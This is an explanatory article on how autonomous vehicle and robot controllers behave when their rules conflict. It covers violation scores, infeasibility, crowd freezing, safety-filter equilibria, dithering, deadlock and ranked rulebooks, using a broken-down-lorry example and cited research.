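# Stop or act: what autonomous vehicles and machines should do when their rules conflict

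## What does it mean for a controller to run out of permitted actions?

An autonomous vehicle, such as a driverless taxi, has a controller that chooses its next movement from what the sensors report. Engineers give the controller rules, such as keeping to the lane, obeying the speed limit and leaving room around people. In ordinary traffic, at least one available movement follows all of them. Occasionally none does, and the controller has run out of permitted actions. This can happen when something blocks the lane, the only way round crosses a line that the car may not cross, and waiting holds up the traffic behind. The controller usually responds by stopping, which does little harm on a quiet street but can be dangerous on a fast road.

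### The controller and its cycle

*When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) describes the order in which a driverless car's software normally works. Perception software finds and labels objects in the data from cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light). Prediction software estimates where those objects will go. Planning software computes a path that avoids collisions and obeys traffic law, and control software turns the path into steering, acceleration and braking. The sensors then report the result and the cycle starts again. Newer end-to-end designs have begun to challenge this division by training one network to go from sensor data to movement, but they must also produce some movement in every cycle. The car's action is chosen in the planning step, so "controller" refers mainly to that step and only loosely to the control software.

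A controller has more time for some decisions than for others. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles in the EU, separates operational functions, which run over milliseconds (braking for a hazard, holding the lane), from tactical ones, which run over seconds (choosing a lane, accepting a gap, overtaking). Whether to pass an obstacle is a tactical decision, so a moving car has seconds to make it.

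An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that together do all the driving within stated conditions. ISO and SAE International's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), the field's standard vocabulary, uses the term only for the top three of its six levels of automation. The stated conditions are the system's operational design domain (ODD), meaning the roads, speeds, weather, hours and so on that its makers designed it for. A robotaxi's ODD might be one city's surface streets in any weather short of heavy snow. The passenger or fleet operator chooses the destination, which is not part of the driving task.

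### Rules, goals and costs

A goal is what the trip is for, such as reaching an address. A rule is a statement that a movement either satisfies or breaks, such as staying in the lane. A cost is a number attached to a movement, such as seconds lost or expected injuries, and the controller looks for the movement with the smallest total. It can still choose an action with a high cost if that action reduces other costs enough, but no reduction in cost permits it to break a rule in the strict sense.

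Papers on planners use the words more loosely. *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) lists "reach the goal" as an example rule, alongside staying in lane and keeping clear of pedestrians, and allows rules to come from traffic law, local culture or customer expectations. *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) defines a rule as a statement that the car should satisfy as far as possible. Each rule has its own violation score, which is zero if the movement keeps the rule and higher for worse breaches. These definitions don't specify how to add the scores of different rules, so the scores don't yet form a single cost.

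With violation scores the title question gets an exact answer. Write $A$ for the set of actions that the controller can choose from, $R$ for its rules, and $\rho_r(a)$ for the score of action $a$ on rule $r$. An action is permitted if it scores zero on every rule. A rule conflict is a situation in which no action does:

$$\{a \in A : \rho_r(a) = 0 \ \text{for all}\ r \in R\} = \varnothing$$

A controller can run out of permitted actions even when each rule is easy to keep on its own, because it may have no action that keeps all of them at once. Whether this happens also depends on which actions people have the planner consider and how they write the rules. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025), a survey of ways to build traffic law into driving software, describes a framework by Manas and Paschke that attaches layers of exceptions to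 a base rule. The base rule forbids crossing a solid line, and an exception removes one kind of conflict by allowing a vehicle to cross with caution to get past a stalled one.

Exceptions to a rule only cover situations that someone anticipated. A police officer who waves traffic through a red light creates a conflict for any controller that has rules about red lights and officers but none about which takes priority. In November 2026 the robotaxi company Waymo recalled its cars over problems with closed freeway lanes and manually controlled intersections, as Hogan reported in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*. Instructions that contradict the posted rules therefore do cause problems for cars on real roads, although we can't tell from the recall alone whether Waymo's software detected a conflict or misread the scene.

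### A broken-down lorry

In an invented example, a car with a working ADS is driving along a two-lane road. A lorry has broken down ahead, half on the verge, and its driver is standing beside it. The car's three rules are to keep 1.5 m from people, not to cross the solid centre line, and not to stand in the lane. It has three options.

- **Option A, wait behind.** The car stands in the lane for 600 seconds, until a recovery truck has cleared the lorry.
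- **Option B, pass wide.** The car leaves the driver plenty of room and travels 40 m over the centre line.
- **Option C, squeeze past.** The car stays on its own side of the line and passes 1.0 m from the driver, which is 0.5 m too close.

Traffic behind rules out reversing, and the rules carry no exceptions. The violation scores are these:

| Option | Keep 1.5 m from people | Do not cross the solid centre line | Do not stand in the lane |
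|---|---|---|---|
| A: wait behind | 0 | 0 | 600 s |
| B: pass wide | 0 | 40 m | 0 |
| C: squeeze past | 0.5 m | 0 | 0 |

Each option in the table breaks exactly one rule, so none follows them all. The scores alone don't rank the options, because some are in seconds and others in metres. Even the two scores in metres measure different things, so 0.5 is not better than 40 in any useful sense. Controllers can treat this table differently depending on whether they discard every rule-breaking action, rank their rules or compare expected results.

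The scores also measure the size of a breach, not its danger. Driving forty metres over the line scores 40 whether the road ahead is straight and empty or bends out of sight. *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* makes a similar point about clearance rules, which set a minimum distance: although a car that always keeps them cannot collide, breaking one does not necessarily lead to a collision. Whether 1.0 m is acceptable depends on the car's speed and on what the driver does next, and the table includes neither.

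A small change in the scene can remove the conflict. If the lorry and its driver stood half a metre further onto the verge, option C would comply with every rule. *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) includes a similar scenario, in which a double-parked vehicle blocks only part of the lane and the planner finds a path round it that breaks no rules.

### Standing still is an action

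Option A, standing in the lane, counts as an action like the others in the table, and it has a score only because the rule set includes a rule against it. Without that rule, option A would be permitted, because a stationary car crosses no line and approaches nobody. The controller would then detect no conflict, and none of its scores would reflect the ten minutes of blocked road. If a rule set has no rule about standing still, stopping will nearly always be permitted, however bad the place.

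The planner in *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles* avoids this with a minimum speed rule, which every halt breaks. In one scenario, a stationary vehicle blocks the lane while another car keeps pace alongside, leaving no gap to move into. The planner halts, breaking the low-priority speed rule. That may well be the right thing to do there, but the planner decides it by comparing stopping with the alternatives, so it treats stopping as one of its possible actions.

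Tandon and colleagues explain that stopping as a reflex assumes that less motion means less risk and that the surroundings will adapt to a stationary vehicle. Sometimes they cannot, as when a driverless car reportedly blocked an emergency medical vehicle heading to a fatal shooting in Austin. Regulators have started to treat obstruction as a consequence in its own right. A draft of the first United Nations regulation on automated driving systems (ADS) contained a requirement about unreasonable disruption to traffic. A British proposal of April 2026 would clarify in the guidance that ordinary waiting, for instance at an unprotected turn, does not violate this requirement (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS guidance and interpretation*, 2026).

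The UN's vehicle-regulation forum adopted global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles on 24 June 2026. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must show that their systems are at least as safe as a competent human driver and comply with the applicable traffic rules. When those traffic rules conflict, no controller can comply with all of them.

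If a controller has stopped behind the lorry to work out whether B or C is better, it is already carrying out A, and the 600 seconds are passing.

### Three reasons for a fallback

A fallback is what a system does when it cannot or should not continue its normal task. For road vehicles, the fallback usually aims at a minimal-risk condition (MRC), a stable state in which the vehicle is usually stopped. Rule conflict is only one reason for starting a fallback, and the lorry example helps distinguish rule conflict from uncertainty and from a fault in the machine.

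In a rule conflict, the controller can have no permitted action even when every component works and it has correctly located the lorry, the driver and the line. Better sensors would not resolve the conflict. Waiting helps only if the scene changes, for example because the driver walks away. Otherwise, one of the rules has to be overridden.

Now suppose that low sun dazzles the cameras, and the perception software cannot determine whether the shape beside the lorry is a person or a warning triangle. This is a case of uncertainty, because a permitted action may exist that the controller cannot identify. If the shape is a triangle, option C breaks no rule. Tandon and colleagues describe how driving software estimates its confidence in its detections, forecasts and plan, and slows or stops when that confidence is too low. Slowing down makes more sense here than in a pure conflict, because a few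 more seconds of sensor data may identify the shape.

A fault is a defect in the car itself. The European Commission defines it as an abnormal condition in hardware or software that can cause a failure. It deals separately with hazards that arise without a fault, such as missed detections, fog and the foreseeable errors of other road users. A fault can remove options (a car that can no longer steer reliably should not attempt B or C). It may also get worse as the car drives on, which is a reason to stop soon that a car without a fault does not have in a rule conflict.

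Leaving the operational design domain (ODD) is most like a case of uncertainty, because the car works but its makers designed it for other conditions. How well it will perform in the current ones is uncertain.

The official definitions cover the three reasons unevenly. ISO and SAE name two triggers for a fallback, system failure and exit from the ODD. BSI's *Minimal risk condition* (2023), an entry in the glossary of Britain's national standards body, gives examples of why a trip might end early: mechanical breakdown, ADS failure, departure from the ODD, and a human driver who does not respond to a request to take over. Neither list includes rule conflict. Under a literal reading of the ISO and SAE definition, a working car that meets the lorry on a road inside its ODD has no reason for a fallback, and its ordinary planning software handles the situation. In a similar ISO and SAE example,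 a system built for motorway traffic jams reaches a crash scene, cannot continue, and asks the person in the car to drive round it, but a robotaxi has no driver to ask.

### Stops, deadlock and dithering

A chosen stop has a condition that ends it. The car moves off when the light turns green, the pedestrian reaches the kerb, or the recovery truck tows the lorry away. In a deadlock, the controller makes no progress and nothing in its own logic will end the wait. Option A is a chosen stop as long as the truck arrives. If the truck never comes and the controller will move only when the lane is clear, the same stop is a deadlock, although an observer couldn't tell the difference for the first ten minutes.

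A long stop is therefore weak evidence that a controller has run out of permitted actions. Motor1's *‘The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won’t Move’* reports that a woman spent 50 minutes behind two Waymo cars at an intersection and finally called the police. The cars may have been deadlocked, but a lost data connection or a mechanical fault would look much the same from outside.

Dithering is switching between options so often that none is completed in time. Passing wide at 5 m/s, the car would spend 8 seconds over the centre line, and a controller that revises its plan ten times a second would have 80 chances to switch. If A and B come out almost equal, small fluctuations in the estimated position of an oncoming car could change the choice repeatedly. The car might then end up stationary astride the line, breaking two rules at once, which is worse than any outcome in the table. Designers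 can guard against this by requiring a clear advantage before the controller abandons a manoeuvre it has begun, but the controller will then respond more slowly when its first choice has become wrong.

A single change of plan is not dithering. In *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*, Potter describes a Waymo car that, on 6 November 2026, edged towards an opening beside California Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic, hesitated, and then joined the queue. Officers had closed the gap in the meantime, which was a good reason to abandon the attempt.

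### Help from a distance

When nothing in the controller's own logic will end a wait, something outside it has to. For robotaxis, this is usually remote assistance, in which human staff answer a vehicle's questions or suggest a path without steering it continuously. AVSC (2023), an industry consortium on automated-vehicle safety, calls the conditions in which a vehicle can request such help "triggers". Its description is broader than the ISO and SAE list because it covers any circumstances beyond what the automated driving system is designed to handle, which could include a rule conflict.

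The helper's powers are narrow. In a February 2026 letter to Senator Ed Markey, which UA.News summarised in *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control*, Waymo wrote that its remote staff make recommendations which the driving system can accept or reject. As an exception, a trained employee can use a tool to move a blocked car forward at up to 2 mph to clear a lane, but Waymo said that nobody had used it outside training. Tesla's remote operators, by contrast, have driven the cars themselves. Under the European Commission's regulation, a remote operator may not drive, but may confirm a manoeuvre that the ADS proposes while the vehicle is at a standstill. The car behind the lorry could therefore stop, propose option B and wait for the operator to confirm it.

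This arrangement suits a car that has already stopped, but not the seconds before it stops, so BSI (2023) excludes the driving task, the fallback and any immediate safety-critical intervention from remote assistance. It also depends on the car calling for help. Philip Koopman, a specialist in the safety of automated vehicles, told AutoVision News, for *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving*, that frequent calls alone are not a safety problem, and that the danger is a confused car that keeps driving when it should have called. Likewise, if a stationary car's software classes the lorry as the end of an ordinary queue, the car will wait behind it without calling for help.

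## Why do rule-following controllers freeze?

A rule-following controller discards every action that breaks a rule and chooses among the rest. It freezes when every action breaks a rule. It can also freeze when a permitted action exists, either because its forecasts make that action look forbidden or because it never commits to it. These causes need different fixes. Relaxing a rule, for example, doesn't help a robot that keeps switching between two permitted actions.

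### No action left

Planning software often treats the choice as an optimisation problem. Each action $a$ has an ordinary cost $J(a)$, such as delay or discomfort, and the rules act as absolute constraints:

$$\min_{a \in A} J(a) \quad \text{subject to}\ \rho_r(a) = 0 \ \text{for all}\ r \in R$$

In the lorry example, waiting, passing wide and squeezing past each violate one constraint, so the optimiser reports "infeasible" and returns no action. It does not return "stop" either, because waiting in the lane was one of the options it rejected. Other code then has to control the car. If that code applies the brakes, the car waits behind the lorry even though nothing has compared waiting with the two alternatives.

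One remedy is to relax a constraint and penalise any violation. Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada (2020), in *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria*, describe a family of robot controllers that require each movement to stay out of the unsafe region and make progress towards the goal. Sometimes no movement does both, so designers keep safety as a hard constraint and add a slack variable $w$ to the progress requirement. The robot may then fall short of the required progress by $w$, with a penalty of $pw^2$, and the optimiser can always find an answer.

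That does not help the car behind the lorry, because its rules clash with one another and not with its goal. The designer would have to give slack to the rules themselves:

$$\min_{a,\,w} \; J(a) + \sum_{r} p_r w_r \quad \text{subject to}\ \rho_r(a) \le w_r \ \text{for all}\ r \in R$$

Every option now has a penalty. Suppose the options are otherwise equal and the designer sets penalties of 1,000 per metre of missing clearance, 1 per metre over the line and 0.1 per second of standing in the lane. Waiting then scores 60, passing wide 40 and squeezing past 500, so the car passes wide. If the designer doubles the penalty for crossing the line, passing wide scores 80 and the car waits. The optimiser now returns an answer, but that answer depends on penalties that no traffic code supplies. Ranked rules avoid the need for these penalties by fixing which rule gives way first.

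### A rule that comes into view too late

Actions a controller took a few seconds earlier can also leave it with no permitted action. *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Mair and colleagues, 2025) describes a car that is overtaking a long lorry on a two-lane road when a no-overtaking sign comes up. The paper's version of the rule requires the car to be in the rightmost lane when it passes the sign. The planner in the paper's experiments plans 2 seconds ahead and replans every half second. While the sign is more than 2 seconds away, every plan complies. Once the sign is within range, the car doesn't have time to finish overtaking, and it can't move back into the right-hand lane because the lorry is there.

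In an invented example, the car drives at 25 m/s, the lorry drives at 20 m/s, and the car has to gain 40 m to get past with a safe gap. Overtaking then takes 8 seconds and 200 m of road, but a 2-second plan covers only 50 m. Each plan was lawful when it was made, but together they left the car with no lawful option. If the planner treats the sign as absolute, it will report "infeasible" while the car is in the overtaking lane at 25 m/s, where an emergency stop would be far more dangerous than passing the sign in the wrong lane.

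Huang and colleagues address this problem by giving the planner an estimate of what lies beyond its horizon. They use reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. In their system, the reward measures by how wide a margin the car keeps each rule. A neural network learns from many simulated drives to predict the future reward from any position, and the planner penalizes positions where the prediction is low. This discourages the planner early on from choosing positions that are lawful now but likely to lead to a breach.

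Huang and colleagues tested this on 100 scenes from drone recordings of German motorways. The recordings contained no no-overtaking signs, so they inserted one into each scene by hand. In one comparison, with the sign at 300 m, a planner without the learned estimate began to score the left lane lower at 250 m, where the sign came within its 50 m detection range. The learned estimate began to fall at about 230 m, and earlier for cars on the left than for cars on the right, which makes sense because a car further to the left needs longer to get back.

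The gain is small, though. At 25 m/s, the extra 20 m gives the planner less than one more second, and the lorry in the invented example needs eight. The evidence consists of heatmaps and learning curves, with no count of how often cars broke the rule, so we can't tell whether the method prevents breaches. For fixed signs, a map that lists them would be a simpler remedy, since a map reaches further than any sensor, but it would not help with rules that depend on other vehicles. One such rule, also tested, forbids driving faster than the traffic to the left, and the network's predictions for it remained erratic.

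### Paths that only look blocked

The planner may find no permitted path through a crowd even though people are walking through it without trouble. Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the robot*, called this the "freezing robot" problem. Once the surroundings become complicated enough, the planner classifies every way forward as unsafe.

Growing uncertainty is one cause. Many planners forecast each pedestrian separately, on the assumption that the person keeps roughly the same velocity. The standard calculation updates the uncertainty of the forecast, a matrix $\Sigma$, at each step:

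$$\Sigma_{t+1} = A\,\Sigma_t\,A^{\top} + F\,W\,F^{\top}$$

The first term carries the existing uncertainty forward, so a small error in speed becomes a larger error in position. The second adds the effect of unpredictable changes of pace, whose size $W$ describes. New measurements keep shrinking $\Sigma$ while the robot tracks someone in the present, but a forecast has no new measurements, so $\Sigma$ only grows. If the robot knows each person's sideways speed to within 0.3 m/s, it can predict their position 5 seconds ahead only to within 1.5 m on either side, even without the second term. Two people walking 3 m apart leave an easy gap now, but in the forecast their zones touch and close it.

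In *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, Trautman (2013) argues that a robot can freeze even if it knows exactly where everyone will walk, so the better forecasts that several research groups have worked on don't address the root of the problem. Suppose that a row of people walks towards the robot shoulder to shoulder. Even a perfect forecast shows no gap wide enough for the robot, so it has to stop or go all the way round, although the people would have let it through. During one run in a cafeteria, a robot hit the wall while trying to get out of people's way.

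The robot freezes because it treats people's paths as fixed whatever it does. Pedestrians in a crowd make room for each other, so they can get through gaps that did not exist a moment before. Trautman's solution is a model called interacting Gaussian processes. A Gaussian process here is a probability distribution over whole paths, which he fits to recordings of people walking. The model assigns probabilities to combinations of paths, including the robot's, rather than forecasting each path separately. In the likely combinations, everyone shifts course a little to avoid the others. The robot then uses its own path from a likely combination as its plan. An extended version also allows for uncertainty about where each person is going, such as the pizza bar or the soda fountain.

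He tested the planners in a Caltech dining hall at peak hours, in 488 runs. At densities near one person per square metre, the extended version did about as well as people steering the robot by remote control. A planner that made good forecasts but did not account for cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often. A widely used method that reacts to nearby obstacles was inadequate above 0.55 people per square metre. The safety result is the more informative part of the study, because a planner designed to rely on people making room could have been less safe. Cameras mounted above the workspace tracked the diners, an advantage that a delivery robot on a pavement would not have.

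Later work on crowd robots, including *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) and *TASC* (2026), accepts this diagnosis, but the remedies vary. *Frozone* (2020) computes the zone where the robot is likely to get stuck and steers away from it. This reduces freezing, but *Frozone* acknowledges that it cannot eliminate freezing without human cooperation. *HiCrowd* (2026) has the robot join streams of pedestrians going its way, and reports less freezing than the methods it was compared with on every dataset. Some of those tests replayed recorded pedestrians who could not react to the robot, so part of the improvement must come from the robot choosing a better path.

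These results are hard to compare because many demonstrations in dense crowds don't report controlled densities, as *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash* (2026) points out. The methods also make different assumptions about other people. According to *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026), planning for the worst case requires only a limit on how people can move, not an accurate forecast, but it is a known cause of freezing in dense crowds. Planning on a forecast allows smoother movement but loses its safety guarantee when someone behaves unexpectedly. If the forecast is wrong, a slow robot in a cafeteria will usually just bump into someone, while a car edging into motorway traffic because it expects the next driver to make room risks a much worse collision.

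### Held still by a safety filter

Some controllers that use a safety filter stop in front of an obstacle they could go around. A safety filter is a program that replaces the robot's desired velocity with the nearest velocity that satisfies the safety rule. If the desired velocity is already safe, the filter doesn't change it. Engineers use such filters for adaptive cruise control, walking robots and aircraft, according to *Dynamical Properties of Safety Filters for Linear Systems* (2026).

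Consider a robot that can move in any direction on a flat floor. Its goal is at the point $(0,0)$, and it wants to move straight there, with velocity $-x$ when it is at position $x$. A round obstacle stands in between, with its centre $x_c$ at $(0,3)$ and a radius $r$ of 1.5. A control barrier function $h$ measures safety. It is positive outside the obstacle and zero at its edge:

$$h(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\lVert x - x_c \rVert^2 - r^2\right)$$

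The safety rule limits how fast $h$ may fall. For a velocity $u$ and a positive constant $\alpha$, it requires

$$(x - x_c)\cdot u \;\ge\; -\alpha\, h(x)$$

The robot may therefore approach quickly from far away but only slowly when close, and at the edge it must not move inwards at all.

Now let the robot start on the far side of the obstacle, exactly in line with the centre and the goal. If its distance from the centre is $d$, the rule becomes a limit on its speed along that line:

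$$u_2 \;\ge\; -\alpha\,\frac{d^2 - r^2}{2d}$$

The rule doesn't restrict the sideways velocity $u_1$. The desired sideways velocity is zero, so the filter leaves it at zero and the robot keeps moving straight ahead. As $d$ shrinks towards 1.5, the right-hand side shrinks towards zero and the robot slows to a halt at $(0,4.5)$. The desired velocity there is $(0,-4.5)$, but the rule permits only velocities with $u_2 \ge 0$, and the nearest of these is $(0,0)$. Moving sideways at $(1,0)$ would also be safe, but it is further from the desired velocity than standing still is, so the robot never reaches its goal even though the filter is working correctly.

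Control engineers call such a resting point an equilibrium. This one is unstable, so a small push frees the robot. At the obstacle's edge, the filter removes the part of the desired velocity that points inwards and keeps the part that runs along the edge. If the robot is at an angle $\theta$ from the resting point, measured round the obstacle's centre, it moves along the edge at speed $3\sin\theta$, away from the resting point. A small error in position therefore grows, and the robot slides round the obstacle. A real robot would rarely stay at the resting point for long.

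Reis and colleagues show that a different preference about the route can turn the same point into a trap. They describe the goal with a function that the controller tries to reduce, $V(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}(6x_1^2 + x_2^2)$, which penalises sideways distance six times as heavily as distance along the line. A robot that moves down the slope of $V$ wants the velocity $(-6x_1, -x_2)$. With the same filter, its speed along the edge becomes

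$$\sin\theta\,(3 - 7.5\cos\theta)$$

This is negative for angles up to about 66 degrees, so the robot moves back towards the resting point, because returning to the centre line counts for more than going round. Unlike this simple filter, Reis and colleagues' controller chooses the smallest adequate command and relaxes the requirement to make progress, but it gets stuck at the same point. In their simulation, even a robot that started well to the side, at $(4,4)$, failed to reach the goal.

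They found that, for this kind of robot, unwanted resting points occur on the obstacle's edge where the direction that most reduces $V$ points straight into the obstacle. Their solution rotates $V$ about the goal as the robot approaches, so that near the edge this direction never points straight into the obstacle. They prove that no resting point then remains on the edge of a convex obstacle, and in their simulations the robot reached the goal from every starting point they tried. The rotation only works if $V$ varies with direction from the goal, because rotating a perfectly round function changes nothing. *On the Undesired Equilibria Induced by Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs* (2021) extends the analysis to a general class of systems, locates all the possible resting points and proposes another modified optimisation.

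Redesign can achieve only a limited amount while the filter stays the same. According to *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026), a filter around a linear controller always has at least one unwanted equilibrium at a round obstacle, and the best possible result is a single unstable one. In its experiment, the original controller had a stable equilibrium that trapped every robot starting in a certain region. After training, all the robots in the test reached the goal. It makes sense that one equilibrium remains, since some robots pass the obstacle on the left and others on the right, and between them there must be a line of starting points from which a robot does neither.

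This evidence comes from proofs and simulations of idealised robots. A car might have more trouble, because it cannot move sideways from a standstill. If it stops just short of an obstacle, it may have to reverse before steering around it.

### Changing course too often

A robot can dither even when its path is clear and its rules don't conflict. *Towards an ethical robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) reports dithering in an experiment with three small wheeled robots in a 220 by 180 cm arena with a virtual hole 60 cm square. Two robots, H and H2, stood in for people. They drove straight ahead and could not sense the hole, but they turned away from anything in their path. The third, robot A, had the hole's location and could save another robot by getting in its way.

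Robot A chose its movements with a simulator. Every half second, the simulator ran about 30 possible next movements 10 seconds into the future and rated the danger of each to every robot. If the others were equally safe whatever A did, A protected itself and continued to its own goal. Otherwise, it chose the movement least dangerous to them.

The experiment had three trials. In the first, A was alone in the arena and avoided the hole every time. In the second, H headed for the hole, and A intercepted and saved it in every run. In the third, H and H2 approached the hole from equal distances. In 33 runs of this trial, A saved one robot 16 times, both 3 times, and neither 14 times (Winfield, 2014, *On internal models, part 2*). Winfield writes that A clearly had time to save one, but it sometimes started towards one robot, detected the danger to the other, turned, and arrived too late for both.

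This happened because the controller had no memory. Every half second it calculated the best movement from scratch, giving no weight to the movement it had already begun. When the two dangers were almost equal, small changes in position could reverse its choice. The successes were also due to chance. The robots never started at exactly the same place or moment, and if the simulator detected one danger clearly before the other, A went to that robot and stayed with it.

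Winfield and colleagues deliberately left out a rule for choosing between H and H2, on the grounds that ethicists should decide it. Almost any rule would have been enough to avoid total failure, however. A reader of Winfield's post recalled the robots in Isaac Asimov's novel *The Robots of Dawn*, which choose at random between equal harms and then stick to the choice. Sticking to the choice matters more than making it at random, since a robot that chose at random again every half second would also dither. But starting afresh each time did let A correct the errors in its simulation as it got closer.

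The 14 failures in 33 runs can't be used to estimate how often dithering occurs elsewhere, because the team tried to balance the two dangers as evenly as possible. Robot A dithered even though it compared outcomes instead of discarding forbidden actions, so the problem isn't limited to rule-following controllers. A rule-following controller can also dither whenever two permitted actions are almost equally good.

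### No guaranteed deadline

Commitment only helps once the controller has made a choice. Lamport (1984) argues in *Buridan's Principle* that if a decision between separate options depends on a quantity that varies continuously, no physical device can be guaranteed to make it by a fixed deadline. The name comes from the old problem of an ass that stands midway between two bales of hay and starves because it has no reason to prefer either.

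His main premise is continuity, meaning that a tiny change in how a physical system starts produces only a tiny change in where it is at any given later time. He also assumes that the options are separate, with no acceptable compromise between them, and that time is limited.

The proof uses the example of a car stopped at an unguarded railway crossing, where the driver either crosses ahead of the train or waits. Let the train arrive at time 0, let $x$ be the time at which the car reached the stop sign, and let $A_0(x)$ be the car's position when the train arrives. If the car came long before the train, $A_0(x)$ is on the far side of the track. If it came after the train, $A_0(x)$ is on the near side. Because $A_0(x)$ changes continuously with $x$, the car is on the track for some arrival time in between. Because the track has width, this is true of a whole range of arrival times. In such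 a case, the driver would behave in a familiar way, starting to cross, hesitating, and moving between brake and accelerator.

Lamport argues that telling unsure drivers to stop doesn't solve the problem, because a driver must then decide, in limited time, whether he is unsure. Random disturbances don't solve it either. They make it nearly impossible to keep someone undecided on purpose, but a disturbance is as likely to push a driver into indecision as out of it. The argument does not depend on how the driver or the machine decides, so it applies to any controller that satisfies the premises.

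Stopping does help in another of Lamport's examples, where a car drives towards a tree in the middle of the road and can pass on either side. If the car has to keep its speed, some starting positions lead into the tree. If it may slow down, it can brake harder the closer its path comes to the tree, and so stop before hitting it. This requires no sharp decision, because braking is a matter of degree. The car may then wait in front of the tree indefinitely, although that is unlikely. Stopping therefore replaces a possible crash with a possible wait, which is an improvement only if the car stops somewhere safe, unlike on the railway track. Aircraft that cannot stop don't have this option, and Lamport proves that some starting positions still lead to a collision even though they can also climb or dive.

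Driving computers also face the problem that Lamport describes. A computer can compare two numbers within a fixed number of steps, but those numbers come from sensors, and converting a continuous signal into digits is itself a decision of the kind he describes. Computer designers met the problem in circuits that had to register whether an outside signal had arrived yet. These circuits occasionally produced a voltage halfway between 0 and 1, and Lamport thinks this probably caused some early machines to fail once or twice a week. Designers reduced the risk by allowing more time. In a well-designed circuit, the probability that the voltage is still between 0 and 1 falls exponentially with time, so a short extra delay makes the risk of failure negligible.

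The principle therefore rules out a guarantee that a decision will come in time, but it doesn't predict how often one will come too late. Lamport leaves open whether such a delay has ever caused a road accident. A car whose electronics settle in far less than a millionth of a second is much more likely to run out of time by switching back and forth between plans. Where a deadline matters, designers can set a time limit and store a fallback plan to use if the limit expires.

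### Two controllers waiting for each other

Two controllers may each work well alone and still end up waiting for each other. Lamport gives the example of Alice and Bob, who walk towards each other and must each choose a side. They will stop before they collide, but there is no limit to how long they may take to get past each other.

At a road junction, the rules can cause the same wait without any indecision. Suppose four driverless cars arrive together at a crossroads where everyone must give way to the right. Each car has another on its right, so all four wait. They are deadlocked even though no car has broken a rule and each has a permitted action, which is to stay where it is. Better forecasts do not help, because each car already correctly predicts that the others will stand still.

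A rule that the first car to arrive goes first resolves the deadlock, unless two cars arrive at almost the same moment. Each car then has to judge a tiny difference in arrival times, and small sensor errors can lead each to conclude that the other came first. If both run the same software and wait the same fixed time before trying again, they may repeatedly edge forward and brake together.

Random delays solve this more reliably. Suppose two cars each wait a random time of up to 3 seconds before moving, and block each other again only if they start within 0.3 seconds of one another. They then have a 19% chance of blocking each other in the first round and a less than 1% chance of doing so three times in a row. The method works only if each car yields when it sees the other move first.

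## Does ranking the rules guarantee that there is always an action?

Ranking the rules guarantees an action under fairly weak conditions, but that action can be to stop. When rules are ranked by priority, the controller breaks a lower one before a higher one. It chooses the option with the least serious breach instead of discarding every option that breaks a rule, which roboticists call minimum-violation planning. Behind the broken-down lorry, such a controller either passes wide or waits, depending on which of two rules ranks higher.

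### Rulebooks

Censi, Slutsky and colleagues introduced the rulebook, the format that most later work on ranked driving rules builds on, in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019). They developed it at the self-driving company nuTonomy, whose production code then had about 15 rules. A rulebook is a finite set of rules with an order of priority. Each rule has a violation score that applies to a whole outcome, including how everyone else on the road moves.

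Censi and colleagues deliberately leave out the idea of infeasibility, because a car has to do something even when every possible outcome is terrible. The scores therefore have to distinguish bad breaches from mild ones. If a speed-limit rule scores 0 for compliance and 1 for any breach, it gives no guidance once the car has to exceed the limit, since 46 km/h and 90 km/h score the same. Censi and colleagues prefer to score the time spent above the limit, or that time multiplied by the excess speed. For collisions with people, they suggest scoring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that a car that cannot avoid hitting someone slows down as much as it can.

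The ranking does not have to settle how every pair of rules relates. One rule may outrank another, as collision avoidance outranks the correct use of turn signals in an example from *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026). Two rules may also have equal rank, or they may be incomparable, meaning that nobody has decided how they relate. One outcome is at least as good as another if, for every rule that the first breaks more badly, it breaks a higher-ranked rule less badly.

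When the order does settle every pair, the choice becomes lexicographic. The name comes from dictionaries, which sort words by their first letter and look at the second only when the first letters are the same. Number the rules from $r_1$ at the top to $r_m$ at the bottom. The controller starts with all its actions, $A_0 = A$, and at each rule keeps those with the lowest score:

$$A_i = \{a \in A_{i-1} : \rho_{r_i}(a) = \min_{b \in A_{i-1}} \rho_{r_i}(b)\}$$

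Any action in $A_m$ is a best action. A lower rule can only choose between actions that tie on every rule above it.

### The lorry again

The car behind the lorry can wait in its lane for 600 seconds (A), pass wide with 40 m over the centre line (B), or squeeze past half a metre too close to the driver (C). Three of the six possible orders give these results:

| Order, highest first | Left after the top rule | Left after the next rule | Choice |
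|---|---|---|---|
| People, standing in the lane, centre line | A, B | B | Pass wide |
| People, centre line, standing in the lane | A, B | A | Wait |
| Centre line, standing in the lane, people | A, C | C | Squeeze past |

Each option breaks exactly one rule, so the controller always takes the one that breaks the lowest-ranked rule, regardless of how large each breach is. In the second row, the car would wait whether the delay was ten minutes or ten hours, and if the recovery truck never came, it would select waiting again in every cycle. A ranked controller can therefore deadlock even though it always has an action to take.

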